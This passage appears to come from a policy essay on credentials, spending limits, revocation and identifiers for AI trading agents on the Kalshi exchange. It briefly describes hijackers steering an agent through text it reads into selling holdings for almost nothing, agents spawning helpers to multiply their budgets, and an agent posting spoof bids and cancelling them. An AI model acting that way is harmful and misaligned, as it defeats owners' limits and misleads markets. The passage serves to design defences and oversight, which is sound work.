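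The limit has to count unfilled bids, or the AI agent could still display a $9,000 bid like the one in the Senate example and cancel it before anyone accepted it.

Sales need separate rules. Kalshi should let the AI agent sell after it reaches its daily purchase limit, since otherwise it could not get out of a losing position. But the proceeds should not raise that day's limit, or the AI agent could sell contracts from earlier days and stake all the money again. A purchase limit does not protect what the account already holds. If the AI agent has built up contracts worth $3,000 over several weeks, a hijacker could make it sell them for almost nothing. The owner could set a minimum price for sales or require personal approval for large ones.

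South and colleagues and NIST both warn that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading them. Requiring an owner to approve every order would therefore probably be less safe in practice than in theory.

### What happens when the owner revokes it

At 2:14 p.m. the owner sees trades that make no sense and revokes the credential. Kalshi has to reject new orders from the AI agent and cancel its unfilled bids. If Kalshi only blocked new orders, the agent's $40 bid might still trade at 2:20.

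Revoking the credential does not undo earlier trades. The owner still holds the contracts bought that morning and can sell them personally or wait for the result. The other AI agent can keep trading Fed contracts because it has its own credential.

The delay depends on how often Kalshi checks for revocations. If it checked every five minutes, the AI agent could keep trading for up to five minutes, but could spend only what was left of its $500. If Kalshi managed the revocation list itself, revocation could take effect almost immediately. The midnight expiry is a backup in case the owner never notices the problem or the revocation system fails.

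Kalshi and any broker that passes on the agent's orders should also be able to suspend the credential. Developers are a harder case. A developer who discovers a dangerous fault should be able to stop every affected AI agent, but this would also let one company stop thousands of customers from trading at once, perhaps minutes before a Fed announcement. It would be safer for the developer to warn Kalshi and let Kalshi decide whether to block purchases while still allowing sales.

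An API key restricted to one Kalshi subaccount already limits how much money an AI agent can lose, but the agent could still bet that money on a football game.

### Stolen keys

NIST notes that people often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where a thief can find them. The weather credential is safer because someone who copies it from a log still cannot sign orders. Each order needs a signature made with a private key that the AI agent never sends.

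A thief who breaks into the owner's computer may be able to copy the private key as well. Giving the credential a short lifetime limits the damage. If it expires at midnight, a thief who steals it at 8 p.m. can use it for only four hours. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) therefore recommends giving each AI agent a short-lived, unique identity. This helps only if renewal requires something the thief does not have, such as the owner's phone, because the thief can complete any renewal that the AI agent can complete alone.

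None of this stops a hijacker who steers the AI agent through text it reads. The real AI agent signs the order with the real key, so every identity check succeeds, and only the limits on contracts and spending restrict the damage. Although a valid signature is good evidence of which key was used, it is therefore weak evidence of who wanted the trade. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to challenge them.

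### Copies and AI agents that create other AI agents

An owner can copy an AI agent in seconds. If both copies use the same private key, the exchange cannot tell them apart. Giving each copy its own key solves this, but their spending limits then add up. If the weather AI agent starts five helpers and each receives a credential with a $500 limit, together they could spend $2,500.

The helpers should therefore share the original $500. Either the first AI agent divides its budget among them, or Kalshi adds up their spending. No helper should have broader permissions than the AI agent that created it, so an AI agent limited to weather contracts cannot create one that trades on elections. According to NIST, a specification called Transaction Tokens is an exploratory attempt to pass authority along such a chain while narrowing it at each step. Revoking the first AI agent's credential should also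 revoke the helpers' credentials.

Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which each AI agent's ID links the agent to those that created it and those it created. They acknowledge that a user can break the link by copying the text of one session into a new one. On an exchange, this would hide the software's history but not its owner, because the new session would still need a credential from an account holder.

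The links also do not cover AI agents that never place an order. If one agent reads the news, a second picks the trade and a third sends it to Kalshi, the order carries only the third agent's identifier. The exchange does not need credentials for the other two, but an investigator needs the owner's logs to find out what they did.

### False and outdated declarations

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. An owner could declare a cautious, well-tested model but connect a home-made one, and Kalshi would still receive correctly signed orders.

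If an AI agent runs on a large company's servers, the company could sign the model's name and version, so Kalshi would not have to rely on the owner. If the agent runs on the owner's computer, special hardware can sometimes attest to which program is running. Knowing the program is less useful for a language-model agent, because its behaviour depends on its instructions. The owner could include a hash of those instructions in the credential. Kalshi could not read the instructions from the hash, but an investigator who later obtained a copy of the instructions could check that the owner had not rewritten them.

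Honest declarations also go out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the original safety document. An exchange should therefore require the exact model version with each new credential, rather than rely on a description the owner filled in a year earlier.

A false declaration could still help the CFTC, because wilfully giving an exchange false information might be much easier to prove than manipulation.

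### Privacy

A permanent identifier on every order would let anyone who could see it follow an AI agent's whole strategy. Other traders might learn that weathertrader-4:8831 always raises its bids after a certain forecast, and then place their own orders first. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular AI agents and their users. Exchanges should therefore keep identifiers out of public trade data, as Kalshi does with traders' names.

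The exchange and the CFTC would still see them, and a breach at either could expose many customers' strategies. It would be safer to store a random code with each order and keep the owner's name and the AI agent's permissions in a separate database.

Giving an AI agent a different identifying code at each exchange would give its owner more privacy but make it harder to detect an agent that posts false bids on one exchange and sells on another. The CFTC could hold the list that connects the codes and consult it only during an investigation. That would revive part of the Regulation AT dispute over source code, although a list of identifying codes reveals far less than a trading program's source code.

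### Owners who do not declare their AI agents

People who plan to break the rules have the least reason to register. An AI agent that controls a web browser can log in with the owner's password and click buttons as a person would, so its orders may look manual to Kalshi.

The exchange can at least require an identifier on every order that arrives through its API, because software sends all of them. That would cover most high-speed trading without the exchange having to guess which traders are human. It would miss AI agents that use the website, but these are slower, and the exchange can limit how many orders an account places there.

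Detecting the other AI agents by their behaviour is less reliable. An owner can add random pauses to an agent's clicks, and a human who trades quickly may look automated. A failed test should therefore lead to a question or a lower order limit, as Chan and colleagues suggest for services generally, and not directly to a fine.

Rewarding registration may work better than trying to detect unregistered agents. An exchange could offer registered AI agents higher order limits, an emergency stop button and spending caps that it enforces itself. Many honest owners would register for the spending cap alone. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

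An owner who doesn't declare an AI agent is still not anonymous, because the account is in someone's name. An investigator can identify the account holder but not the software's version or permissions. An identifier scheme would do almost nothing about the worst case, which is an undeclared agent that trades through a rented account.

### Why an identifier does not prove intent

If the AI agent in the Senate example had carried a complete credential, an investigator would have known its owner, model version and spending limit within minutes, but not which of the four explanations for the false bids was true.

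The credential would make some of the explanations easier to test. Investigators could use the exact version to re-run the AI agent and the hash to check whether its instructions are the original ones. If Kalshi had earlier warned the owner about that AI agent, the owner could not claim to have thought the warning was about another one. The permissions are less informative, because permission to trade Senate contracts does not cover spoofing them, and an owner who wanted false bids would be unlikely to say so in a signed file.

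A truthful record that an AI agent chose an order can help the agent's owner, because cancelled bids are weaker evidence of a person's intent if an agent chose them than if the person placed them by hand, as Igor Oystacher did. This gives honest owners a reason to declare their AI agents, but it also gives a dishonest trader a reason to place spoof orders personally and label them as the agent's. To catch that, an investigator would have to compare the exchange's records with the agent's logs to check whether the agent produced those orders.
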